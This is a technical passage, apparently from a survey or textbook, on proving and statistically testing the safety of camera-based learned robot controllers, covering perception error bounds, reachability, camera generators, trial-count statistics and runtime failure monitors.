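The proofs so far give the controller the state, or a measurement with a known error limit. A controller that flies by camera receives an image instead. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes the closed loop as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), C(P(x(t)))),

where the camera P turns a state into an image and the network C turns the image into a command. Reachability tools and certificate checks can bound f and C over a whole set of states, but P has no known equation, because it depends on every surface, lamp and shadow in view.

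Proving the claim for every possible image is hopeless. There are about 10^9864 possible 64 × 64 greyscale images with 256 brightness levels. Almost all of them are noise that no camera will record, and the network may well output a dangerous command for some of them.

Researchers studying image classifiers usually take a recorded image and let each pixel vary a little. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) explain in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that this doesn't work for a moving camera, because a slight change of camera angle can change every pixel. For example, a black pixel turns white when the edge of a white gate moves across it. Limits on pixel variation wide enough to include the new view would also include nearly every other image.

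The available remedies are to bound the error of a network that estimates the state from images, verify the closed loop assuming a bounded estimation error, or replace the camera with a model whose output a verification tool can bound.

### Bounding the error near labelled images

*Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) splits the controller into two parts. A network estimates the robot's position from camera images, and an ordinary controller acts on the estimate. The network is trained on images labelled with the true state. Together, the camera and network act as a position sensor with error e(x) at state x, so the proof needs a bound on e(x) but not an equation relating the image to the state.

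Near a labelled position x_d, suppose the error changes by at most S per metre. Then

|e(x)| ≤ |e(x_d)| + S‖x − x_d‖.

For example, suppose the network's error is at most 0.05 m at every labelled position, S is 2, and the labelled positions lie 0.1 m apart along a line. Every point between them is within 0.05 m of a labelled position, so the error there is at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.15 m. On a three-dimensional grid with the same spacing, the centre of a cell is 0.087 m from the nearest labelled position, and the bound rises to 0.22 m. A room of 6 × 6 × 3 m needs about 115,000 labelled images at this spacing, for a single heading and no tilt. Halving the spacing lowers the bound to 0.14 m but needs about eight times as many images.

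The weak point is the slope bound S, which Dean and colleagues estimate by sampling densely around each training point and taking the steepest slope they find. The true slope can be steeper between samples, and their correction for this requires another smoothness constant that is also unknown. If a network suddenly stops detecting a landmark, there may be no useful value of S.

### When the robot drifts away from its data

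The bound holds only near labelled images, so the controller has to keep the robot there. For example, if the robot that follows a line with the command u = −0.1x acts on the estimated position x + e, its command becomes u = −0.1(x + e). A constant error e makes it settle at −e, so an error of up to 0.15 m can hold it up to 0.15 m from the line. The bound stays valid if the labelled positions extend at least 0.15 m to each side of the line.

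Images from ordinary demonstrations are all taken on the line. With S = 2, the error at a distance D from the line can then be as large as 0.05 + 2D. The robot can drift as far as the error, so the condition is D ≤ 0.05 + 2D, which doesn't limit D because every distance satisfies it. The danger is real, because the network may output −x when the robot is at x, and the controller would then push the robot further away. With S = 0.2, the condition becomes D ≤ 0.05 + 0.2D, and the drift is at most 0.0625 m.

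The general result has the same form. Let R be the largest error at the labelled positions, D₀ the robot's distance from the data when perception is perfect, and G the most by which the loop magnifies a perception error. (For the line-following robot, G is 1.) If SG is below 1, then

D ≤ (D₀ + GR)/(1 − SG) and error ≤ (R + SD₀)/(1 − SG),

provided that D stays within the radius where S is valid. The printed theorem leaves out the S before D₀, which makes the error bound too small whenever S is above 1. Dean and colleagues also show that the condition on SG is sometimes necessary. For one simple system, they construct a perception error with slope 1/G that stops the robot from settling at its target.

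Experiments tested the idea on a simulated vehicle that moved like a point mass, using dashboard images of 800 × 600 pixels. One of the perception networks needed about 30,000 training images. Controllers designed to keep G small kept the vehicle near the training data, while two standard designs drove it away until both perception and control failed.

A barrier function can allow for the same error by subtracting a margin, as the output barrier functions described earlier do. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) uses a margin that grows with the size of the command, because the effect of a strong command is less certain when the state is uncertain. The paper also calculates how much error the barrier can tolerate at each state, and from that how many labelled images are needed nearby, with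 more needed where the barrier tolerates less error.

The test used a simulated Segway viewed through a fixed virtual camera, with 800 labelled images and an assumed error limit of 0.2. From the same start, the Segway left its safe set under a standard barrier filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The estimation error in the robust run peaked at 0.201, slightly above the limit the guarantee assumes.

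### Planning inside a trusted region

A single image does not show how fast a drone is moving. *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) therefore trains a network to recover only position and tilt. A second program, called an observer, estimates the velocities as well by predicting the motion from a model and correcting the prediction with each new image.

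The planner computes two tubes around every candidate path. One bounds where the robot can be, and the other bounds the error in the state estimate. The tubes depend on each other because an estimation error disturbs the controller. For the quadrotor, a lasting estimation error can add up to 4.5 times its size to the tracking error, under the distance measures used in the proof. The planner rejects any path whose tubes touch an obstacle or leave the trusted region, where the training data are dense and both the controller and the observer are known to converge.

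The tubes need a limit on the perception error, and Chou and colleagues offer three:

- one constant for the whole region, which is simple but loose if the error has a spike anywhere
- the local bound from the worked example, which grows with the width of the tube
- the worst training error inside the tube plus a constant that depends on S and on the gaps in the data.

The simulated quadrotor moved in a vertical plane and had six state variables. Its network had five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and learned from 140,000 colour images of 48 × 48 pixels. The quadrotor stayed within its tubes in all 150 planned flights. It left its tracking tube in 61 of 150 flights when the planner ignored the limits of the trusted region, and in 142 when the planner assumed perfect state estimates. Some of these flights ended in crashes.

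Chou and colleagues' guarantee is weaker than it sounds. They use extreme-value statistics to estimate its constants from samples, and the stated confidence is exact only with infinitely many samples. They also assume a known map. Their quadrotor tests used noiseless images from the same renderer as the training data.

### Verifying the loop under a bounded error

An analyst who already has a controller can leave the image out and ask how much estimation error the loop survives. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, do this by working backward from failure. In the notation used earlier, and without other disturbances, the calculation becomes

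V_{k+1}(x) = min( l(x), min over e of V_k(f(x, π(x + e))) ).

The error e may take its worst permitted value at every moment, so the result also covers errors that persist.

One case study is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from a wing-mounted camera. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated test images and asked how wide the error limits could be before the safety proof failed. For an aircraft starting on the centreline and a horizon of 20 s, the proof succeeded with limits that contain 99.68 percent of the test errors. It failed with limits that contain 99.7 percent, but succeeded at that level for other values of the controller's two adjustable constants.

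Coverage of 99.68 percent of images can mean much lower coverage of whole runs. If the controller used ten independent images a second, a 20-second run would use 200, and the chance that all their errors fall within the limits would be 0.9968^200, or about 53 percent. An error outside the limits need not cause a failure, but the proof doesn't cover a run that includes one.

The second case study is a rover whose controller is a network trained to imitate an MPC expert. In the dark, its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second along each axis. Alpha-beta-CROWN bounded the steering commands that the network could give under such errors, for each cell of a grid over state and time. The backward calculation then used those bounds over a horizon of 5 s. The unsafe region was consistently larger for the network than for the expert. Imitation error and loose bounds together account for the difference.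 Lin and colleagues then used the result to decide when the rover must switch on its headlights, which reset the error to zero.

In a simpler rover problem, a popular tool that propagates sets produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the backward method did. But the backward method used a grid with 100 points in each of four dimensions for the first rover, and a similar grid would be unmanageable for a full quadrotor model.

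This analysis takes its error limits from test images and does not examine the network that processes the images. The proof's reliability therefore depends on how well the test images represent what the camera will see in use.

### Replacing the camera with a generator

Many cloned controllers map images directly to commands without estimating a position, so the verifier needs something in place of P. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator g(x, z), a network that produces the image for state x. The ten numbers in z stand for everything else that affects the view, such as lighting and road texture. The generator and the controller are both networks, so a verifier can treat them as a single network.

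The method works in four steps:

1. Draw N starting states at random from the conditions of use.
2. For each start, bound the commands over every permitted z and push them through the dynamics.
3. Repeat for K steps, letting z change freely each time, and count the starts for which every reachable state is safe.
4. Subtract √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) from the share of safe starts. With confidence 1 − δ, the result is a lower bound on the probability that a new start is safe.

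Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, so the amount to subtract is 0.03. If 1,900 starts passed, then, with 95 percent confidence, at least 92 percent of all starts would be safe. Ma and colleagues call this guarantee semi-probabilistic because it is a probability over starts but a worst case over z.

The step from the generator to the real camera relies on one assumption, that for every state and environment some z gives an image within a distance ε of the real one. To test this, Ma and colleagues searched for the best z for each image in a test set and reported the average squared difference. The search may miss the best z, in which case the test is stricter than necessary. But the theorem requires a limit on the *largest* difference, and the average can be small even if a few images are far off.

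For the aircraft and the two lane-following tasks, the images were only 8 × 16 pixels. These controllers were first trained to imitate a PID expert, and further training shrank the computed bounds, which made the networks easier to verify. One task used a real model car, for which the researchers adapted a simulator-trained generator with 400 hand-labelled photographs. In the 2025 version of the paper, they also compressed the generator into a smaller network to speed up verification, so the proof there applies to the compressed generator.

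The simulated drone used greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, and its generated images were visibly less precise. An older training method that has to verify the controller over all possible inputs failed completely on these images. The safety properties that Ma and colleagues list for the drone require an altitude between 0.2 and 15 m and tilt angles below 1.2 radians (69 degrees), but they do not require the drone to avoid the obstacle in front of it.

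*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses a learned camera model with random inputs, but divides the whole set of starting states into cells. For each cell, the method first simulates many random starting states and inputs, which takes little compute and finds most of the failures. It then tries to prove the remaining cells safe with forward and backward reachability. Any failures it finds are in the modelled loop, so someone still has to check whether the real camera can produce the images involved.

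### Drawing the scene from known parts

Estornell and colleagues avoid learned generators because their accuracy is hard to determine. They describe the image as a background with separate parts in front, each moving in a known way as the state changes. In Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms, the picture of the first arm rotates with the first joint. The picture of the second arm rotates with the second joint and shifts with the end of the first arm.

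For a range of angles, such as 45 to 50 degrees, an existing tool bounds the brightness of each pixel between two linear functions of the angle. The method then layers the parts and uses CROWN to pass these bounds through the controller. Because the bounds depend on the angle, they preserve part of the correlation between state and image, as CROWN did for state and command in the two-neuron example.

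The computed sets are guaranteed to contain every state that the simulated loop can reach. The analysis covered colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels and controllers with six layers, on three standard control problems. However, the sets were useful for only a few time steps and tended to be looser for larger images. Bounding the Acrobot image took about 2 seconds at 10 × 10 pixels and 26 seconds at 100 × 100.

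### What each method covers

| Work | Images | Network that reads them | Time covered | Assumption about the camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, Matni and colleagues | Up to 800 × 600 | One convolutional layer and a linear map | Unlimited | Error changes slowly near labelled images |
| Chou and colleagues | 48 × 48, colour | Five hidden layers of 1,024 | One planned path | Estimated error limit holds in the trusted region |
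| Lin and colleagues | Not analysed | Not analysed | 5 to 20 s | Every error stays within the chosen limits |
| Ma and colleagues | 8 × 16 and 64 × 64, grey | Controller and generator together | K steps | The generator can closely match every real image |
| Estornell and colleagues | Up to 100 × 100, colour | Six layers | A few steps | The image consists of known parts that move as described |

The methods that handle large images or long horizons leave the image out of the proof, and the rest are limited to small images or short runs. For comparison, the racing network described earlier takes 300 × 200 pixel images as input. With any of these methods, a proof about a real camera depends on an assumption that someone has to test on real images.

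### Glare, dirt and new buildings

A proof about a synthetic camera covers only the images that the camera model can produce. When low sun hits the lens or the drone enters a building absent from the training data, the assumption in the table fails and the theorem no longer applies to the flight. Average image quality may not reveal the problem, as FalconGym's rendering faults showed.

Widening the model solves part of the problem. Ma and colleagues trained their lane-following generator on several simulated towns and conditions. The transformations that Estornell and colleagues use have parameters for brightness and contrast, so a proof could include uniform dimming, although they left these parameters out of their tests. A smear of mud would need many more parameters because its shape and position are unknown, and neither approach covers a new building.

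The camera model may not need to produce realistic images, though. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* points out that camera images affect the closed loop only through the controller's commands, so a substitute camera need only lead to the same commands. The model can leave out trees if they don't affect a lane-following network's commands, but leaving out glare that hides the lane marking is still a problem. The model is also specific to one controller, so it has to be checked again if the controller is retrained.

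These proofs reduce a question about whole flights to a question about single images. If the loop tolerates an error of 0.15 m, researchers can check whether the network stays within that limit by carrying the camera through the real building, with low sun and a dirty lens, and comparing the network's estimates with those from a motion-capture system. The check may quickly show that the errors are too large, since FalconGym's position estimates were typically off by more than 0.15 m.

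Such measurements can be used to estimate a probability but not a worst-case limit, and images taken through the same dirty lens are not independent tests. The drone also needs a detector of unfamiliar images and a way to stop safely without its camera, to handle conditions that nobody thought to measure.

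## Testing by repeated trials

Many learned controllers act on camera images in surroundings that nobody can model well enough to prove the controller safe. A tester can still run such a controller many times, count the failures and use the count to bound its failure rate.

### Trials without a failure

Suppose each run succeeds with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in n runs is then pⁿ. If p were below 0.05^(1/n), that chance would be less than 5 percent. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that

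p ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

| Clean runs | Success probability is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 50 | 94% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

For large n, the bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, so showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. If each flight takes two minutes including the reset, 2,995 flights take about 100 hours. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about three million flights without a failure, or about 11 years of flying day and night.

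With a trustworthy model of the random effects, a computer can calculate such small probabilities instead. Katz, Julian and colleagues did this for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021). They divided the states into cells and used a verification tool to find every action the network could choose in each cell. They then calculated an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state, assuming the network chose the worst of those actions each time.

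### Trials with some failures

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the rule to k successes in n runs. It is the value of p at which the chance of k *or more* successes is exactly 5 percent. With 49 successes in 50 runs, it is 91 percent, compared with 94 percent for 50 out of 50. A test that tolerates failures needs more runs to support the same claim:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed to show 95% | Runs needed to show 99% |
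|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

Clopper–Pearson is slightly too cautious. The number of successes is a whole number, so the bound usually holds more often than the stated 95 percent of the time. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, use a tighter bound that removes this excess by drawing a random number U between 0 and 1. With X as the number of successes, the bound is the p that solves

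Pr(X > k) + (1 − U) Pr(X = k) = 0.05.

Setting U = 0 gives the Clopper–Pearson bound. The randomised bound holds exactly 95 percent of the time and, on average, falls no further below the true rate than any other bound with that property.

Vincent and colleagues applied it to a cloned controller that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink, with nothing else on the table. They then added other objects and ran 50 trials in each of two settings. With no other red object in view, the arm succeeded 38 times, and the lower bound on its success rate was 64.1 percent. With a second red object, it succeeded 4 times, and the bound was 3.5 percent. Clopper–Pearson would have given 64.0 and 2.8 percent, so the refinement made little difference here.

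A low lower bound can also result from too few trials, so an upper bound is more useful for showing that the second red object lowers the success rate. With 95 percent confidence, the success rate with that object present is at most 17 percent.

The randomised bound is awkward to use in a safety claim because it depends on a random number, U. After 50 clean runs, the bound is 94 percent if U = 0, 95.5 percent if U = 0.5, and 100 percent if U is above 0.95. Anyone who can redraw U can therefore raise the bound without another flight. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem and is only slightly more conservative.

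### How close the robot came to failing

A count of failures treats a flight that misses a tree by a centimetre like one that misses it by a metre. Recording the least distance to an obstacle in each flight preserves this information. Let F(d) be the probability that a flight comes within d of an obstacle, and Fₙ(d) the share of n test flights that did. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives, with 95 percent confidence and for every d at once,

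F(d) ≤ Fₙ(d) + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 50 flights, the added term is 0.173. An exact calculation, which Vincent and colleagues recommend, lowers it to 0.170. If 2 of the 50 flights came within 0.3 m of an obstacle and 10 came within 0.5 m, the true probabilities of coming that close are at most 21 and 37 percent, respectively.

This bound adds the same amount at every distance, so it is weakest for the rare close approaches that matter most. Even if none of the 299 flights came within 0.2 m, the bound could not rule out that 7 percent of all flights would.

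The smallest recorded distance gives a much better result. After 299 flights, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that at most 1 percent of flights would come closer than the closest one so far. This holds for any distribution of distances, and nobody has to choose a threshold in advance. (Conformal prediction uses a similar ranking argument to set alarm thresholds.)

### The test plan

All these bounds assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution. Vincent and colleagues therefore advise writing a plan before the first run that specifies how to draw starting conditions and how many runs to do. Departing from the plan can lead to a much stronger claim than the evidence supports.

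Suppose one in ten permitted starting positions is close to a wall, and a drone crashes on half of its flights from those positions but never from anywhere else. Its true success rate is 95 percent. A tester who picks the starting positions by hand and avoids the wall can record 299 flights without a crash and claim a 99 percent success rate.

Repeating a few starting conditions has a similar effect. If success depends only on the layout of the scene, ten clean runs on each of five layouts amount to five independent trials, which demonstrate a success rate of at least 55 percent, rather than the 94 percent that fifty independent trials would. *SiMDex* (2026) repeated the same five layouts in two rounds and states that its reported spread measures repeatability, not variation between layouts. Dependence can also arise within a long run. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark,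 each job starts from the state that earlier jobs left behind, so the whole run counts as one trial.

Stopping a test when the results look good can make a controller appear to meet any target success rate below 100 percent. A tester who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get 50 clean flights in a row. With a controller that succeeds 90 percent of the time, this takes 1,930 flights on average, and the last 50, taken alone, appear to show a success rate of at least 94 percent with 95 percent confidence.

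Milder versions also raise the chance of wrongly passing a controller. Suppose a tester plans 59 flights, extends the test to 93 after one failure, and extends it again to 124 after two. Each number comes from the table above, but the table applies only if the tester chose one row in advance. If the true success rate is exactly 95 percent, the chance of wrongly passing the controller rises from 5 to 9 percent.

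Test conditions must also stay the same, since lighting alone can change the results, as Cowling's side experiment showed. Suppose a drone completes 59 clean flights, 40 in daylight and 19 at dusk. Together, the flights support a success rate of at least 95 percent for that mixture of light. The dusk flights alone support only 85 percent, which is the relevant figure if customers fly in the evening.

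The plan should also define in advance what counts as a failure and which runs are invalid, because testers may be tempted to blame a crash on the battery afterwards. Any change to the controller restarts the count. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recommend describing how the robot failed as well as counting the failures, since a drone that lands early and one that hits a person may each count as one failure.

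### Stopping early within the rules

Sequential tests let a tester look at the results after every run. In one such test, the tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.025 after each success and by 0.525 after each failure, and stops when it reaches 20. If the true success rate is 95 percent, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.025 + 0.05 × 0.525 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5 percent. The same limit holds if the success rate is lower.

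A score of 20 therefore shows a success rate above 95 percent, however often the tester checked the score. Because the tester can continue after a failure, reaching that score takes 122 runs without a failure instead of 59, and each failure adds about 26 to the number of successes needed.

Researchers mostly use sequential tests to compare two controllers. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, run both controllers in each round and multiply the score by

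1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old controllers' results, between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts ξ using earlier rounds only. With ξ fixed at 0.5, the new controller would need eight wins without a loss to reach 20. The results can be partial credit for finishing part of a task. On existing data from simulated tasks, this reduced the number of runs by about 70 percent compared with a test of fixed size. For safety, r could be the least distance to an obstacle, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

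An earlier method, STEP, handles only success-or-failure results but is close to optimal for small tests. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, applied it to two versions of a towel-folding controller that succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials each. STEP would have reached a decision after 19 to 23 trials of each version, depending on the maximum number of trials set in advance. For two controllers that put a carrot on a plate in 68 and 76 percent of trials, 100 trials each were not enough to reach a decision. Even when a comparison shows which controller is better, both may still be unsafe.

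### Trial counts in 2026

Tests of large general-purpose robot controllers are mostly too small to support safety claims. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that papers on multi-fingered hands typically run 10 to 20 real trials per condition and give no confidence intervals. Even if every trial succeeded, this would show with 95 percent confidence only that the true success rate is at least 74 percent for 10 trials, or 86 percent for 20. *SHAPE* (2026) also uses 20 trials per task, but reports Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals over the 60 trials of three tasks.

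Small tests are unreliable even for comparing controllers. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per controller. It also warns that trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator.

One of the most careful studies, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used 50 real rollouts for each combination of task, controller and condition, 1,800 in all. The operators did not know which controller they were running. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026) describes a refinement of this design, in which the operator runs all the controllers in random order from one starting arrangement before setting up the next arrangement. Changes in light, wear and attention then affect all the controllers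 about equally.

The Toyota study also shows why tests should include unfamiliar conditions. In simulation, controllers pretrained on many tasks and then fine-tuned beat single-task controllers in 3 of 16 tasks under normal conditions and in 10 of 16 under deliberately changed conditions. Fifty rollouts without a failure would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the success rate is at least about 94 percent for one task in one set of conditions.

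### Bounds over unseen environments

The bounds so far require fresh trials after training. With PAC-Bayes theory ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), the training environments can also count as evidence, but the bound then includes a correction for how much the controller adapted to them.

Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, applied this to a robot arm that grasps mugs. They first cloned 300 demonstrations with a network that takes ten extra numbers z as input. Different values of z produce different grasps, so a probability distribution over z is a distribution over controllers. In a second phase, they kept the network fixed and changed the distribution from the initial P₀ to a better P, using N simulated environments, each with its own mug and starting position. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of these environments,

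failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training environments + √((KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far P is from P₀. The inequality holds for every P at once, so training can search for the best one. With N = 500 and δ = 0.01, the correction is at least 9.2 percentage points, even if P equals P₀. A tighter version of the inequality gave a final guarantee of 93.0 percent success, and the arm succeeded in 98.4 percent of 500 new simulated environments.

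Those 500 new environments would have given a better guarantee by themselves. For 492 successes in 500, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate is about 96.5 percent, at the same 99 percent confidence. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when environments are too scarce to set some aside for testing. The PAC-Bayes guarantee covers the average over controllers drawn from P, so if a manufacturer draws one z and installs it in every robot, the guarantee does not apply to that particular controller.

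For the harder task of steering a mobile robot past furniture by camera, training in 1,000 environments gave a guaranteed success rate of only 74.1 percent, compared with 79.9 percent in tests. An earlier paper, *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), includes tests with a small drone flying among obstacles.

The training environments were all simulated, so the guarantees do not extend to hardware. On a real arm, the mug controller succeeded in 74 of 75 trials. A box-pushing controller had a lower bound of 88.8 percent on its success rate. In three sets of 15 real trials, it succeeded 12, 13 and 14 times, or 86.7 percent overall. Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in the dynamics caused the shortfall, but a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

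### Validating a copy of a tolerant MPC

When the expert is a model predictive controller and a model exists, a trial can test more than whether the robot failed. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, proceed as follows:

1. Design the MPC so that it remains stable and within its limits even if every command is wrong by up to η.
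2. Train a network to copy it.
3. Simulate the *network* from random starts, and at every state it reaches, compare its command with the MPC's.
4. Pass a run only if the difference never exceeds η before the system reaches a region where a simple controller is known to be safe.

A run that passes the test is safe for all time in the model, because the network stayed within a tolerable error of the MPC. In the line-following example, the expert stays within 0.2 m of the line despite errors of up to 0.02 m. Copy A passes because its error is always 0.02. Copy B fails as soon as it leaves the line, because its error is already 0.023 at x = 0.02.

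Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to put a lower bound on the probability that a new run passes. They subtract a margin from the share of test runs that passed, as Ma and colleagues did for camera controllers. For a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, 99.87 percent of 34,980 runs passed, so they can say with 99 percent confidence that a new run has at least a 99 percent chance of passing. The procedure, including generating the training data, took about 500 hours on a four-core computer.

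Their procedure adds runs until the result passes, which is the stopping problem described above, and the published result is right at the threshold. The claim still holds because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose for success rates near 100 percent. Even with no failures, it requires 26,492 runs to show a success rate of at least 99 percent at this confidence, while the zero-failure rule requires 459. For the reactor, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound would still be above 99.7 percent after correcting for a thousand looks at the data.

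Nubert, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator*, applied the method to a real KUKA arm. They allotted part of the tolerated error to the difference between the model and the robot, which they measured, and the rest to the network's error in copying the MPC. The network had about five million weights and learned from 50 million examples. It computed a command in 1 ms, 200 times faster than the MPC.

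The learned controller did not pass validation because its copying error was within the limit at only about 90 percent of sampled points. If the points were independent, a two-second run of 50 commands would have a 0.5 percent chance of staying within the limit throughout. Nubert and colleagues saw no failures in the experiments they report, but they acknowledge that 90 percent of points is not enough to guarantee whole runs. For a quadrotor, the same test could provide the evidence about command errors that the tube method lacks.

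A bound supports a safety claim only if it applies to the quantity in the claim. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) also applies Hoeffding's inequality to simulated runs, but by default it averages a score for stability and a score for staying within limits. That average can be 99 percent even when 2 percent of runs break a limit.

### When 5 percent of deployments are different

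Every bound in this section holds only for the distribution the tester sampled from. Small changes to the conditions can affect performance, and their effects are hard to predict. In simulations by Vincent and colleagues, changing the colours of a can and the floor greatly reduced one controller's performance, while turning a cube blue barely reduced another's.

Suppose 299 clean runs have shown a success rate of at least 99 percent, but 5 percent of real deployments fall outside the tested conditions, where the success rate is an unknown s. The overall success rate is then at least

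0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × s.

This is 99.05 percent if s = 1, 96.55 percent if s = 0.5, and 94.05 percent if s = 0. In the worst case, the failure rate is about six times the rate the tests seemed to allow, and the chance of 50 deployments without a failure drops from 61 to 5 percent.

More tests of the same kind barely help. With 2,995 clean runs instead of 299, the worst case rises only to 94.9 percent, and no number of such runs can raise it above 95. But 59 clean runs in the unusual conditions would show that s is at least 0.95, which lifts the overall figure to 98.8 percent. (The two bounds hold together with 90 percent confidence, since each may be wrong 5 percent of the time.)

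The claim that no more than 5 percent of deployments fall outside the tested conditions also needs evidence. To support it with 95 percent confidence, testers need a random sample of 59 deployments, all within those conditions, and a reliable way to tell whether a deployment is within them.

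## Monitoring the controller in use and stepping in

Test results apply only while the robot operates in conditions like those of the tests. A runtime monitor checks whether it still does. At each step, the monitor computes a score from the robot's observations or the controller's commands and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A person, a safety filter or a fallback controller then has to step in.

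### What a monitor can measure

Many monitors measure how far the current observation lies from the training data. They usually compare features, which are numbers a network computes from an image, rather than raw pixels. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far away an observation is in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between features. For example, if one feature has a standard deviation of 2 in the training data and another has 0.1, a deviation of 1 is half a standard deviation for the first feature and ten for the second.

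Random network distillation is an alternative that needs no distance formula. One network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, which has fixed, random weights, on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs tend to differ on unfamiliar observations, and the size of the difference is the score.

Unfamiliar observations can be harmless, and a controller can fail on familiar ones. Every demonstration in Cowling's study started with the arm in its rest pose, so a distance score would probably have stayed low for the arm that never left that pose.

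Other monitors measure disagreement among commands, for example by comparing the commands from several trained copies of the controller. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) tested this with five copies on a robot-arm task and reported an AUROC of 0.525. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The copies had learned from the same demonstrations and tended to give the same wrong command.

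Diffusion-based controllers generate commands from random numbers, so a monitor can also sample several commands from a single network. Their variance can be misleading. Suppose half the samples steer a drone left around a tree (−1) and half steer it right (+1). Their variance is 1, the same as for commands spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, although only the even spread suggests that the controller has no clear plan. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, since with eight equal bins across that range it is 1 bit for the left-or-right samples and 3 bits for the even spread.

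If failed runs are available, a network can learn a failure score directly from examples of success and failure. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) extends this to commands the robot has not yet carried out, by predicting where a proposed command would lead and scoring the result.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold from calibration runs, which are successful runs that played no part in training the score. Each run contributes one number, its highest score. With N runs and a permitted false-alarm rate ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these numbers, where

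k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a rate of 5 percent, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

The proof uses only ranks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is in the top five, which has a probability of 5 percent.

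Each run has to contribute a single number because the robot checks its score many times during a run. If the score exceeded the threshold at 5 percent of steps, and the steps were independent, a successful run of 50 steps would have a 92 percent chance of at least one false alarm.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that could have been collected. About 1 in 40 sets of 99 runs gives a threshold with a true false-alarm rate above 10 percent. A threshold set from only ten runs cannot guarantee a rate below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, because a new run has that chance of scoring higher than all ten.

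This argument does not guarantee that the monitor will catch failures. A monitor that assigned each run a random number would have the same guaranteed false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and would catch only 5 percent of failures. The guarantee also lapses when conditions change, which is when a monitor is most needed. In a new building, scores might rise so much that every flight triggers an alarm, or fall so much that the monitor misses failures.

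### Monitors trained without failures

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a failure detector that needs data only from successful runs. Its best-performing score uses a network trained to convert observations from successful demonstrations into random noise of a standard size. The score is the squared length of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. Scores rise and fall during a task, so the threshold varies with time. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that a new successful run stays below it throughout with a chosen probability.

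Xu and colleagues tested several scores on four simulated arm tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and wiping up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the scores reached about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. These figures use whichever score worked best in each case, so someone who had to choose a score in advance would probably do worse.

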